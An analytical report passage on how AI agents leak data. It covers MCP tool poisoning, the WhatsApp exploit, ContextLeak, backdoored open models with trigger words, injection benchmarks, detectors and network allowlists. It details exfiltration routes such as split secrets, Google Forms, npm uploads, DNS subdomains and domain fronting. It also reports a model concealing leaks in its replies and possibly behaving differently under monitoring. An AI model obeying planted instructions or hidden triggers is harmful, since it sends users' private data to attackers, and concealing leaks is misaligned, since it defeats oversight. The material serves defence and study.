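Instructions hidden in a tool's description (tool poisoning) can influence the model even if it never calls the tool, because the context contains every tool's description. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that a description is free text that the protocol doesn't validate and most monitoring systems don't see. The same is true of the text explaining each of a tool's inputs.

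In April 2025 Willison illustrated the attack with a tool that adds two numbers but also accepts a text note. Its description includes instructions for the model to read a private file and copy the contents into the note. The tool's code sends the note to an outside server and then returns the correct sum. The model reads the file with a different tool, so restricting the files that the malicious tool's code can open would not prevent the theft.

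A poisoned tool description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a tool whose instructions apply only once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then forwards the whole conversation to the server. The trigger could instead be valuable data in the conversation, such as an access key. Someone who tried the tool for a few minutes before approving it might see only normal behaviour.

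### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that one server's description can misdirect another server's tool. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server, which could list chats and send messages, and to a server of their own, which appeared only to offer a fact of the day. The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers' server supplied a harmless description when the user installed it, and the user approved the tool.
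2. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with false instructions about how to send WhatsApp messages. The host didn't tell the user about the change.
3. When the agent next sent a WhatsApp message, the model followed these instructions. It addressed the message to the attacker's number and added the chat history from its context.
4. The WhatsApp server sent the message as usual.

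The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the chats, because it keeps a message secret from everyone except the recipient, who was the attacker here. Invariant Labs also points out that sandboxing the malicious server would not have stopped the attack, since the server only supplied text.

The user still had to confirm the message before the agent sent it. But Cursor's confirmation window showed only a phone number for the recipient, and only the beginning of the message was visible unless the user scrolled sideways. MCP recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs, but this helps little if the stolen data is off the screen.

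Two days after publishing, Invariant Labs added a second test without a malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing planted instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts when it read the list of chats. A user who connects WhatsApp to an agent is therefore exposed to anyone who has their phone number, even if no server is malicious. The researchers found this attack slightly harder than the first and suggested that models may give more weight to a tool's description than to its results. This is plausible, but they didn't report a success rate for either test.

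### ContextLeak

The descriptions in these examples contained explicit commands, which a careful reader might notice. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions that look like ordinary documentation and only imply that the tool needs the user's information to work properly.

One paper gives three conditions for stealing an agent's context through a malicious tool. The agent has to choose the tool, it has to include the context in the tool's inputs, and the tool's code has to send those inputs to the attacker. Earlier research had mostly dealt with the first and third conditions. If the attacker runs the tool's server, the inputs reach the attacker without any special code.

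The researchers had a language model write the tools' names and descriptions and optimised them automatically against 800 simulated users. They then tested the tools on 200 other simulated users with different requests, conversation histories and sets of legitimate tools.

| Information the attacker wanted | How often the agent chose the malicious tool | How much the attacker recovered when it did |
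|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | Nearly all (0.99 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy) |
| The conversation history | 89% | Most (0.85 on the same scale) |
| The list of installed tools | 86% | About 65% of the names |

A tool often receives much of the user's request in normal use, so the near-perfect recovery of requests is less alarming than it looks. A much cruder attack in the same study got its tool chosen only 14% of the time, but in those cases it recovered requests with a score of 0.84. The result for conversation histories is more worrying, because few tools require what the user said earlier, and the crude attack scored only 0.57 on histories.

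These agents ran on Qwen-3-8B, a small open model that the researchers had also used to optimise the descriptions. The tools also worked on commercial models. In the test with users' requests, GPT-4.1 chose the malicious tool 60% of the time, GPT-5.1 71% and GPT-5-mini 81%, and the recovery score was at least 0.91 for all three. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the tool less often, in 22 of 100 attempts to steal conversation histories, but when it did, the score was still 0.77.

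Claude's lower rate may be partly because it had 20 tools to choose from, since Jia and colleagues found that the attack weakens as the number of tools grows. They also suggest that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow a tool's description more faithfully. Their results don't fit this well, since the attack succeeded more often against GPT-5-mini than GPT-5.1 when the target was the user's request. The study can't show how the stronger models released since then would behave.

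The study also assumes that the user has already installed the malicious tool, and it covers only some of what an agent's context can contain. In most cases the agent called only the malicious tool, so the context held no results from legitimate tools. If Maria had installed such a tool, the attacker would have got what she typed but probably not the contract, which her assistant would have opened later. Jia and colleagues leave the theft of other tools' results to future work.

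### Code on the user's own computer

A malicious server running on the user's computer can steal files without influencing the model, because it usually has the user's permissions. Trail of Bits found that many MCP programs store long-term API keys, which work like passwords for online services, in unencrypted files that any account on the machine can often read. A malicious server that found such a key could use it to collect data directly from the service, even after the user had uninstalled the server.

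Bugs in MCP servers can also let other programs send out a user's data. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026) describes a flaw in a WhatsApp MCP server. Before version 0.2.1, part of the server accepted requests from other programs on the computer without requiring a password, so those programs could send WhatsApp messages as the user and attach the user's files.

A remote server can't normally read local files. But Shen and colleagues cite a critical 2025 bug in mcp-remote, a program for connecting to remote servers, that let a malicious server run commands on the user's computer while the program and server were arranging a login. They say the bug affected hundreds of thousands of developers' set-ups, though this figure measures exposure, not attacks.

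### A backdoored model

The model itself can be the malicious component. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the new version. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) studies what happens if that training adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker has chosen.

In one scenario, the attacker publishes a model as a specialist assistant, such as one for people caring for relatives with Alzheimer's disease. A user downloads it and gives it access to a store of personal details and to a search tool. When the user's question contains certain ordinary words from the field, such as the name of a drug, the model looks up the stored details and encodes them in a request to the attacker's server, which poses as a source of reference material. The model also answers the question, so the user has no obvious reason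 to suspect anything.

Zhang and Pei put such backdoors into three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. When a question contained the trigger words, the model made both the lookup and the outside request 94% to 99% of the time. With triggers of two or more words, it did so for at most 0.3% of unrelated questions. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, fell by less than 1%, so a company that tested only the quality of the answers would be unlikely to find the backdoor.

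This attack requires only two parts of the lethal trifecta, private data and a way to send it out. It doesn't need the third, untrusted content, because the attacker's instructions are already in the model's weights. Filters that inspect search results are of limited use because the model has already sent the data out before any results come back.

The filters could still stop the attacker's server from using its replies to draw more information out of the user. Zhang and Pei tested whether they would, using replies that looked factual but hinted at the details the attacker still lacked. Between 81% and 87% got past both a ranking system and one of two widely used filters. From these rates, they calculated that the attacker could collect at most about 7.8 of 10 personal details in five turns of conversation, assuming a fully cooperative user. If each turn had only a 50% chance of keeping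 the user engaged and the trigger active, the figure would fall to about 2.6.

All the tests used invented personal data in a closed environment, and Zhang and Pei don't report finding such a model in circulation. They suggest preventing any single task from both reading stored details and making arbitrary outside requests, and checking the model's tool calls for long encoded strings. They also recommend tracing where a downloaded model came from and testing it for backdoors by watching its tool calls as well as its answers. They haven't tested any of these measures, though the first would break the sequence of actions the attack depends on.

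### Vetting

The simplest vetting is to check who published a server. This would have been enough to reject postmark-mcp, because Postmark's documentation didn't list it. Finding out whether a server is malicious is much harder. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises a study by Song and colleagues in which many users had trouble identifying malicious servers and existing audits were inadequate. It also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that such servers are cheap to make and hard to detect.

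Nobody could keep a complete list of bad servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) estimates that more than 21,000 MCP endpoints were reachable over the internet in May 2026, of which the researchers confirmed about 640 servers. Of 464 servers they reached in one scan, 193 were unreachable about three days later. These figures don't include servers that run only on users' computers, as postmark-mcp did. A company can more realistically vet the few servers its staff need and block the rest, though it would probably still have approved Asana's server.

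### Pinned versions and signatures

Pinning means installing one exact version of a program and refusing automatic updates. Pinning a clean version of postmark-mcp would have kept out the malicious line, but not for users who first installed version 1.0.16, which already contained it. Pinning also delays fixes, such as the one for the WhatsApp server that exposed users' files. Customers can't pin a hosted server like Asana's, because the operator can change the code at any time.

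Pinning the server's version would not have prevented the attack in the WhatsApp demonstration, because the same code supplied both the harmless description and the malicious one. A host could save the tool description that the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes. This also works for hosted servers, but it can't detect a change in what the server does with the data it receives.

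Shen and colleagues note that MCP doesn't require proof of a server's identity or proof that its contents are unaltered. The measures they propose include digital signatures. If Postmark had signed its official server, anyone who checked for the signature would have recognised the copy as fake. But a signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, because a dishonest developer can sign a malicious server.

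### Description scanners

Several programs scan tools' descriptions for hidden instructions. Jia and colleagues tried four detectors on 200 of their malicious tools and 200 legitimate ones. The detectors raised false alarms on at most 2% of the legitimate tools but missed 97% to 100% of the malicious ones, whose descriptions contained no explicit commands. One of the four, Ant Group's MCPScan, was built for MCP and missed all the malicious tools. It can also analyse a tool's code, but the code of these tools was harmless.

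Scanners should do better against blunt instructions like those in the WhatsApp demonstration, if they rescan the tool's description whenever it changes. They can't detect thefts like postmark-mcp's, where the description of the tool's visible function can be entirely accurate.

Checking what the model is about to send to a tool would address the leak more directly. But Jia and colleagues point out that tools often need information from the conversation, so a strict check would also block legitimate requests.

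### Isolation

Running a local server in a sandbox limits which files its code can open and, if the sandbox also restricts network access, where it can send them. This is a good defence against a server that reads files directly, but it doesn't stop the model from passing data to the server, as in Willison's example, because the model can read the file through a different tool.

To prevent that, the host has to keep the servers' tools apart in the model's context. If the fact-of-the-day server had been in a different session from WhatsApp, its description could not have affected any WhatsApp message. Maria could likewise get her shipping quotes in a session that contains only the freight server and type in the weight and dimensions herself. The freight company would then receive only what she typed, but her assistant could no longer look up the dimensions in the contract.

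Running a server in a separate session can't protect the data it needs to function. An email server has to receive every message it sends, so postmark-mcp would have stolen the same emails even in its own session.

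## How well models and detectors resist planted instructions

Separate sessions limit what a deceived model can leak. To make deception rarer, developers also train models to ignore planted instructions and add detectors that look for them. Recent models resist much better than those of 2025, but an attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test setting and how many attempts the attacker had.

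### How a test works

A test based on Maria's assistant would have four parts. The user's task might be to summarise the inbox. The planted instruction would be a paragraph in one of the emails, and the attacker's goal would be to make the assistant send a contract price to an outside address. A success check would determine whether it did, usually by searching the record of the agent's tool calls for the price and the address. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

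A search of the record gives the same result every time, while a language model acting as judge might not. But the search finds only what the tester thought to look for, so it could miss a price the agent wrote out in words. The test also has to measure whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that refused to open any email would never leak one.

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark from ETH Zurich, applied this design to 97 tasks in settings such as email and banking. Its attacks succeeded against the best agents of the time in fewer than 25% of cases, and adding a detector lowered the success rate to 8%.

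Many tests count other attacks along with data theft. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which gives agents long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, counts ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems as well as exfiltration. The overall rate from such a test measures how often an agent obeys an attacker, and some of those failures involve no leak.

### Attacks that adapt

The simplest tests use a fixed collection of attacks. They cost little to run and make it easy to compare two versions of a model under the same conditions. But developers can train their models on attacks that have become public, and a model may learn to recognise those without getting much better at resisting new ones. The security company Gray Swan, which publishes test results for dozens of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps its test items private for this reason.

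A real attacker can watch an attack fail and change it. Adaptive tests imitate this by letting a person or a program revise each attack to suit the defence. They produce higher success rates than tests with fixed attacks because the attacker searches for the defence's weak points. Google has warned that adaptive attacks can make basic defences ineffective, according to The Hacker News (2025). Choquette-Choo, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models against a sophisticated adaptive adversary. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models automatically.

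*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), using attacks tailored to each defence. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They used substantial resources, so an ordinary criminal would probably do worse. Still, a near-zero success rate for a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence works.

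The attacker's skill matters too. Gray Swan runs public competitions to collect new attacks, and its tracker covers 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 participants had any success. The competitions include jailbreaks, so the 2.8% isn't a success rate for data theft. These uneven results suggest that an average over all attackers understates what the best ones can do.

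### Results for recent models

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table includes Anthropic's results, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

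| Test | Model | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |
| Constrained coding environment | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Graphical interface | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
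| The same | Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Coding, adaptive attacks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| The same | Claude Fable 5 | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| The same | Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 2.8% | The Decoder |
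| The same | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| OpenAI's indirect injection tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |

Resistance to planted instructions can depend more on the setting than on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding environment, but when it operated a graphical interface, persistent attackers usually got through. Anthropic's additional safeguards cut their success by just over a quarter. A company that used the coding result to choose an agent for browsing websites would badly underestimate the risk.

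Comparisons within one test are more informative and show rapid improvement. On a 19-scenario Gray Swan benchmark developed with the UK's AI Security Institute, a single injection attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, the rate for Claude Mythos Preview was 0.1% and stayed near zero after 100 attempts.

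The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 can't be compared directly. OpenAI's 3.77% is an average per attempt across its own test environments, while Gray Swan's 2.8% is the rate after 15 attempts with different attacks and tasks. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's. An indirect attack arrives through a tool, for example in an email or a web page. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a similar gap between the two for a later model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. About 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded, which is the relevant figure for an agent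 that reads strangers' emails.

No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but that doesn't rule out vulnerabilities. If those scenarios were a random sample of everything the agent might meet, up to 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Attackers don't choose at random, however, and will look for whatever the testers left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

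PromptArmor says FrontierBreach is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in finding such attacks. But if it is right, the model's perfect scores on other benchmarks partly reflect the limits of those tests.

A model's score may also differ from that of the product built on it. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 with safeguards that can send a request to a different model when they detect a risky subject such as hacking. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 succeeded against the fallback model. A safeguard against one kind of misuse can therefore leave an agent more exposed to another kind of attack. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra,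 and results for the older models can't establish how well the new ones resist planted instructions.

### An MCP benchmark

Most of these tests don't examine the connections between MCP servers. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), used MCPBench, a benchmark of 847 scenarios. On average, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without Maloyan's defences and 12.4% with them.

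Most of the defences work outside the model. One allows only the tool calls listed for the current session and attaches a cryptographic code to each message to detect tampering. Another runs agent-written code in an isolated environment. Others record where data came from and restrict its movement between servers. The session list would block an unexpected tool, but a permitted call with a valid cryptographic code can still be harmful. In GitLost, for example, the agent leaked a private file through a comment it had permission to post.

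The improvement is large, but about one attack in eight still succeeded. The 53.7% figure is an average over the thesis's scenarios and models, so it isn't an estimate for the newest commercial agents. The ContextLeak results aren't comparable because they cover only attacks through a malicious tool that the user has already installed.

### One attempt or a hundred

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, that chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt and reaches about 63% at the 100th.

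| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Cutting an attack's success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% means an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of succeeding at least once. This is a real gain if each attempt takes the attacker money or effort, but it matters less if a program can send a thousand emails overnight.

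In practice, attempts on the same target are often not independent, because a failure lowers the chance that the next attempt will work. Some targets are harder than others, and a string of failures suggests that this target is one of the hard ones. In an extreme case, if 1% of agents obeyed every planted instruction and the other 99% obeyed none, an attacker who picked one agent at random and tried 100 times would still have only a 1% chance of success.

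The Opus 4.5 results fit this pattern. If attempts were independent, a 4.7% success rate per attempt would give at least one success in 10 attempts about 38% of the time, and in 100 attempts about 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap was even wider for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface without safeguards. At 17.8% per attempt, independent attempts would have reached the measured 78.6% after about eight tries, but the attackers needed 200. Evidently, almost all attempts failed in some scenarios.

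Estimating the risk of many attempts from the success rate of one can therefore exaggerate the danger to a single well-protected agent. It can also understate the danger, because a fixed p doesn't account for what attackers learn between attempts. An attacker who can see the agent's replies, as in a public help desk, may use each failure to improve the next attempt. The GitLost researchers succeeded this way after Copilot refused their first request.

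Defenders can learn from failed attacks too. A company that notices a suspicious email can block the sender, and an attack that leaves a public GitHub issue may attract attention. Which side learns faster depends on how visible the attempts are to each.

None of this helps much against an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit. The expected number of successes across many targets depends only on the average success rate. Dependence between outcomes changes only how the successes cluster. For example, a weakness in one widely used model might cause dozens of leaks at once and none at other times.

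### Detectors

A detector is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that tries to catch planted instructions the main model might obey. One kind screens incoming text. In Maria's case, it would read each email before the assistant did and remove or flag any that seemed to contain instructions for software. Another kind screens tool calls, comparing what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for.

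Input detectors can stop an attack before the planted text affects the model's decisions. But they have to judge text by its wording, which is how the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier. A detector strict enough to flag every request would make the assistant useless.

A tool-call detector has more evidence because it examines the action itself. If Maria asks for a summary of her inbox and the agent tries to send a contract price to an unfamiliar address, the mismatch is obvious however innocent the email looked. The mismatch is harder to spot when the user has asked the agent to "deal with" the mail, since sending a price might be part of the job. An attacker's explanation may also mislead a detector that is itself a language model, if the detector reads the planted text. Any tool-call detector has to check the call before the software carries it out. The Silent Egress experiment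 showed that screening only the agent's final answer is too late.

Judging a detector requires knowing both the share of attacks it misses and the share of harmless items it flags. A detector that never raised an alarm would have no false alarms but would miss every attack. The detectors that Jia and colleagues tested came close to this, flagging few legitimate tools but missing nearly all the malicious ones. Most detectors produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more ordinary work.

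Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose Maria's company receives 10,000 emails a month, of which 20 contain planted instructions, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It would catch 19 attacks, miss one, and flag about 100 harmless emails, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Staff reviewing the flagged emails might soon start releasing them without reading them carefully. If the software deleted flagged emails automatically, the company would lose about 100 harmless emails a month.

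The miss rate also depends on which attacks are used. A vendor may find that its detector catches 95% of a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker who can test against the same detector will send only the ones that get through.

### Is partial protection worth having?

Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security that is "very much a failing grade". Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, but prompt injection has no equivalent defence. If an attack always fools the model and a detector misses 5% of its variations, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

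The developers don't claim to have solved the problem either. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal testing found a new class of attacks on the Atlas browser's agent. OpenAI responded with a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. Google favours defence in depth, which means using several defences in case one fails. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them), red-teaming and threat analysis among the company's methods. The case for this approach is that no single layer has to be perfect to be useful, just as spam filters and fraud checks make email and banking much better even though they miss things.

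A detector adds less protection if it tends to miss the same attacks that fool the model. Suppose 1% of attacks fool the model, and the detector misses 5% of attacks whether or not they fool the model. Then only 0.05% succeed, and a hundred independent attempts have about a 5% chance of at least one success, compared with 63% without the detector. If both are language models with similar training, the same wording may fool both, and the chance of success would be higher.

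Maloyan found evidence of such shared weaknesses in models that grade other models' answers, which is similar to what a detector does. Attacks that worked on one open model transferred to another up to 62.6% of the time. Using different kinds of models still helped. A committee of seven reduced the success rate of attacks on the most vulnerable model from 73.8% to 19.3%. In separate tests, a defence with several layers reduced the attack success rate from 90% to between 15% and 25%. These reductions are large, but much smaller than multiplying the layers' miss rates might suggest.

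Willison and the developers disagree less about attack success rates than about how to act on them. A lower rate prevents thefts, especially where attackers get few attempts and can't see the results, so a resistant model and a detector are worth using. But they don't justify connecting an agent to both a payroll database and an inbox that anyone can write to, because the attacker can keep sending emails and a single success could expose every salary. Google DeepMind's defence in depth also covers the application around the model, according to The Hacker News. Controls in the application can block an action even when the model and the detector have both failed to catch the attack.

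## Restricting network access

One such control limits which servers the agent can contact. How well it works depends on which servers remain reachable and whether the limit covers all of the agent's tools.

### A bug report that leaks code

OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, part of the Codex documentation, describes a simple attack that a network limit can stop. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue that looks like an ordinary bug report. The issue claims that a one-line command causes an error and asks for the output. Codex runs the command to reproduce the bug, as a human developer might, and this sends the project's latest commit (its most recent saved change) to an outside server. OpenAI mentions only the commit message, but the command would also send the changed lines of code.

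If the agent had no internet access, the command would fail and the commit would stay where it was. The command would also fail if the agent could reach only a short list of sites that didn't include the attacker's server.

### From no access to decrypted traffic

In Codex's cloud version, the agent works offline by default. Before it starts, a setup script with full internet access downloads the software that the project depends on. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, any passwords and keys that the user has stored for the environment are available only to the setup script, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. This arrangement suits programming, where most downloads are predictable, but it is less convenient when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package.

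"Offline" describes only the commands that the agent runs. As Anthropic points out, isolating an agent doesn't change what it sends to its model.

A slightly looser option is to let the agent read the web only from a cache. Codex's search tool does this by default, returning pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. The attacker's server never receives a request, so the attacker can't see which addresses the agent wrote or which pages it chose. This should defeat the attacks on ChatGPT and Claude that encoded each letter of the stolen data as a visit to a different page. The agent may miss recent pages, and cached pages can still contain planted instructions, so OpenAI advises treating them as untrusted. Users who turn off Codex's sandbox get live results by default. OpenAI (2026) allows its own staff to use only cached search in Codex.

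Many tasks need some live access. An allowlist permits certain domains and blocks the rest. Usually a proxy, a program that relays the agent's requests, enforces the list. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox, because an agent that could change the proxy's settings could add an attacker's domain to the list. Anthropic's Claude Code uses this design for the commands it runs when its sandbox is on. On Linux, a sandboxed command has no network connection of its own and can reach the internet only through the proxy.

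The proxy can also hold the agent's passwords. The agent sends a request without a password and the proxy adds it before forwarding the request, so a deceived agent has no password to leak. But the agent can still misuse the access that the password provides. Anthropic recommends checking that an agent with broad permissions on an allowed service can't use that service to send data elsewhere.

Some allowlists also restrict request methods. Codex's cloud version can limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which would stop the command in OpenAI's example because it uses POST. But a GET request could still carry the commit in its URL, so restricting methods does little to keep data confidential unless destinations are restricted too.

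Finally, a proxy can decrypt the agent's traffic and examine it. Used alone, this is the loosest of the controls, because a request can go anywhere unless its contents look suspicious. Most designs that decrypt traffic therefore also restrict destinations.

### One request through a proxy

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the firewall around the agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows. Suppose an agent runs a program that contacts api.github.com over an encrypted connection:

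1. The program tries to connect to api.github.com directly.
2. A rule in the operating system redirects the connection to the proxy. This happens even if the program ignores its own proxy settings.
3. The proxy reads the host name, which the program sends unencrypted as it opens the connection. It checks the name against a list of blocked domains, then a list of permitted ones.
4. If the name is on the blocked list or on neither list, the proxy returns an error and the request goes no further.
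5. If the name is on the permitted list, the proxy connects to GitHub and passes the encrypted data back and forth without reading it.

A second set of rules, on the host machine, drops any traffic that doesn't go through the proxy, so if the proxy crashes, the agent loses its connection instead of gaining an unrestricted one. An attacker with full control of the host could remove these rules, but could read the secrets there anyway.

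In this mode the proxy can record the host name, port and time of the connection, but encryption hides the rest of the request, including its method. Downloading a public library from github.com and uploading a customer list there therefore look much the same to the proxy, apart from the amount of data moving in each direction.

GitHub's firewall can also decrypt the connection, though this option is off by default. The proxy can then read the full address and, for example, permit only one organisation's pages. It can also limit which HTTP methods the agent uses, which it couldn't do for encrypted requests. To decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate in place of the site's, and the agent's environment must trust that certificate. Programs that accept only the site's own certificate stop working. The proxy's private key also becomes worth stealing, so GitHub creates a new one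 for each run and deletes it afterwards.

A proxy can decrypt traffic without checking it for secrets. Docker's *Network policies* describes sandboxes with a proxy that decrypts traffic by default, partly to add passwords to requests, but its filter doesn't inspect the content. Claude Code's experimental decryption option replaces placeholders with real passwords and also adds no content filter.

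Without decryption, the proxy also has to rely on the host name it receives. Because many sites share the same hosting network, a program can name a permitted site when it opens the connection, then request a different one inside the encrypted traffic. Anthropic and Docker both warn that this technique, called domain fronting, may bypass their filters.

DNS lookups can also leak data. GitHub's firewall lets the agent look up names only through approved resolvers, by default Google's. GitHub presents this as a defence against such leaks, and it blocks queries sent directly to an attacker's server. But a lookup sent through an approved resolver can still carry a secret to the attacker in a subdomain. Claude Code's proxy avoids this by looking up a name only after it has passed the allowlist.

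### Silent Egress

The Silent Egress experiment compared several of these controls with instructions to the model. Lan and colleagues tested one model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They planted instructions in a web page's body, title, description or link text, telling the agent to send a secret either whole or in four pieces. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

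The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 runs (88.1%), and in 95% of those its reply gave no sign of the leak. It never contacted the server in 120 other runs with harmless pages, so the planted text was the cause.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. It succeeded in 60% to 90% of runs, depending on the combination, compared with at least 96.7% when the agent sent the secret whole. But a four-character piece can look like routine data to a filter that examines one request at a time. Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26.3% of runs with split secrets and 96.7% of runs with whole secrets. For the first three requests with split secrets, they report only 15.8%, which must be an error because their definition counts any leak in the first request as a leak in the first three.

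They then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send the secret | Runs in which it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the prompt and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
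| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter on words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter on random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

Even with the best combination of prompts, the secret leaked in 17 of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 37% and 75%, but even the low end is far too high. With the allowlist, the model still tried to send the secret every time, but the software blocked every attempt.

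The zero for the allowlist came from an easy test. The attacker's domain was evil-collector.net, which Lan and colleagues chose because it was plainly external, and the list contained only four domains. Any working allowlist would have blocked it. The test confirms that the rule doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, but it didn't cover attackers who use a domain on the list. The test of the filter on suspicious addresses was even easier, since the filter blocked addresses containing "collect", a word that appears in the attack addresses printed in the paper.

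The set-up also favoured the attacker. Besides placing the secrets in the context, the researchers gave the model a minimal system prompt, explicit instructions for calling tools and the unfiltered text of each page. But the instructions they planted were blunt, so they call their success rates a lower bound. The set-up raised the 88% and the blunt instructions lowered it, and the experiment can't show which effect was larger.

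The last two rows of the table are hard to interpret. A filter that examines outgoing requests shouldn't change how often the model attempts to send them, but attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when monitoring is active, but they don't explain how the model would detect it.

The filter on random-looking values would also never block an encryption key written in hexadecimal, however long the key was. The filter blocks values of more than 10 characters whose Shannon entropy exceeds 4 bits per character. Shannon entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the value made up of the i-th distinct character, and it can't exceed log₂ k for a value with k different characters. Hexadecimal uses only 16 characters, so its entropy is at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits per character, which doesn't exceed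 the filter's threshold.

### How an allowed domain can leak data

An allowlist limits which companies' servers the agent can reach, but an attacker may be a customer of the same companies. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) describes several ways to exploit this.

Shared hosting can undermine a domain allowlist. A developer who wants an agent to reach a single storage folder at Amazon or Microsoft may permit every address that ends in the provider's domain. Anyone can rent space there, so the rule also permits connections to a server that an attacker rents from the same provider.

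An attacker can also use an online form to extract data through an allowed domain. Organisations that use Google Workspace often permit docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. The attacker can create a form and give the agent a link to complete with the data as the form's answers. According to PromptArmor, this sends the data with a GET request, so blocking other HTTP methods wouldn't stop it.

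The agent can also upload data to an attacker's account. Anyone with a free account can publish a package to the npm registry, which coding agents need for JavaScript packages, and anyone can create a public repository on GitHub. The planted instructions can include a key to the attacker's account, so the agent doesn't need its own. Publishing a package or pushing code requires HTTP methods other than GET, so limiting which methods the agent can use would help.

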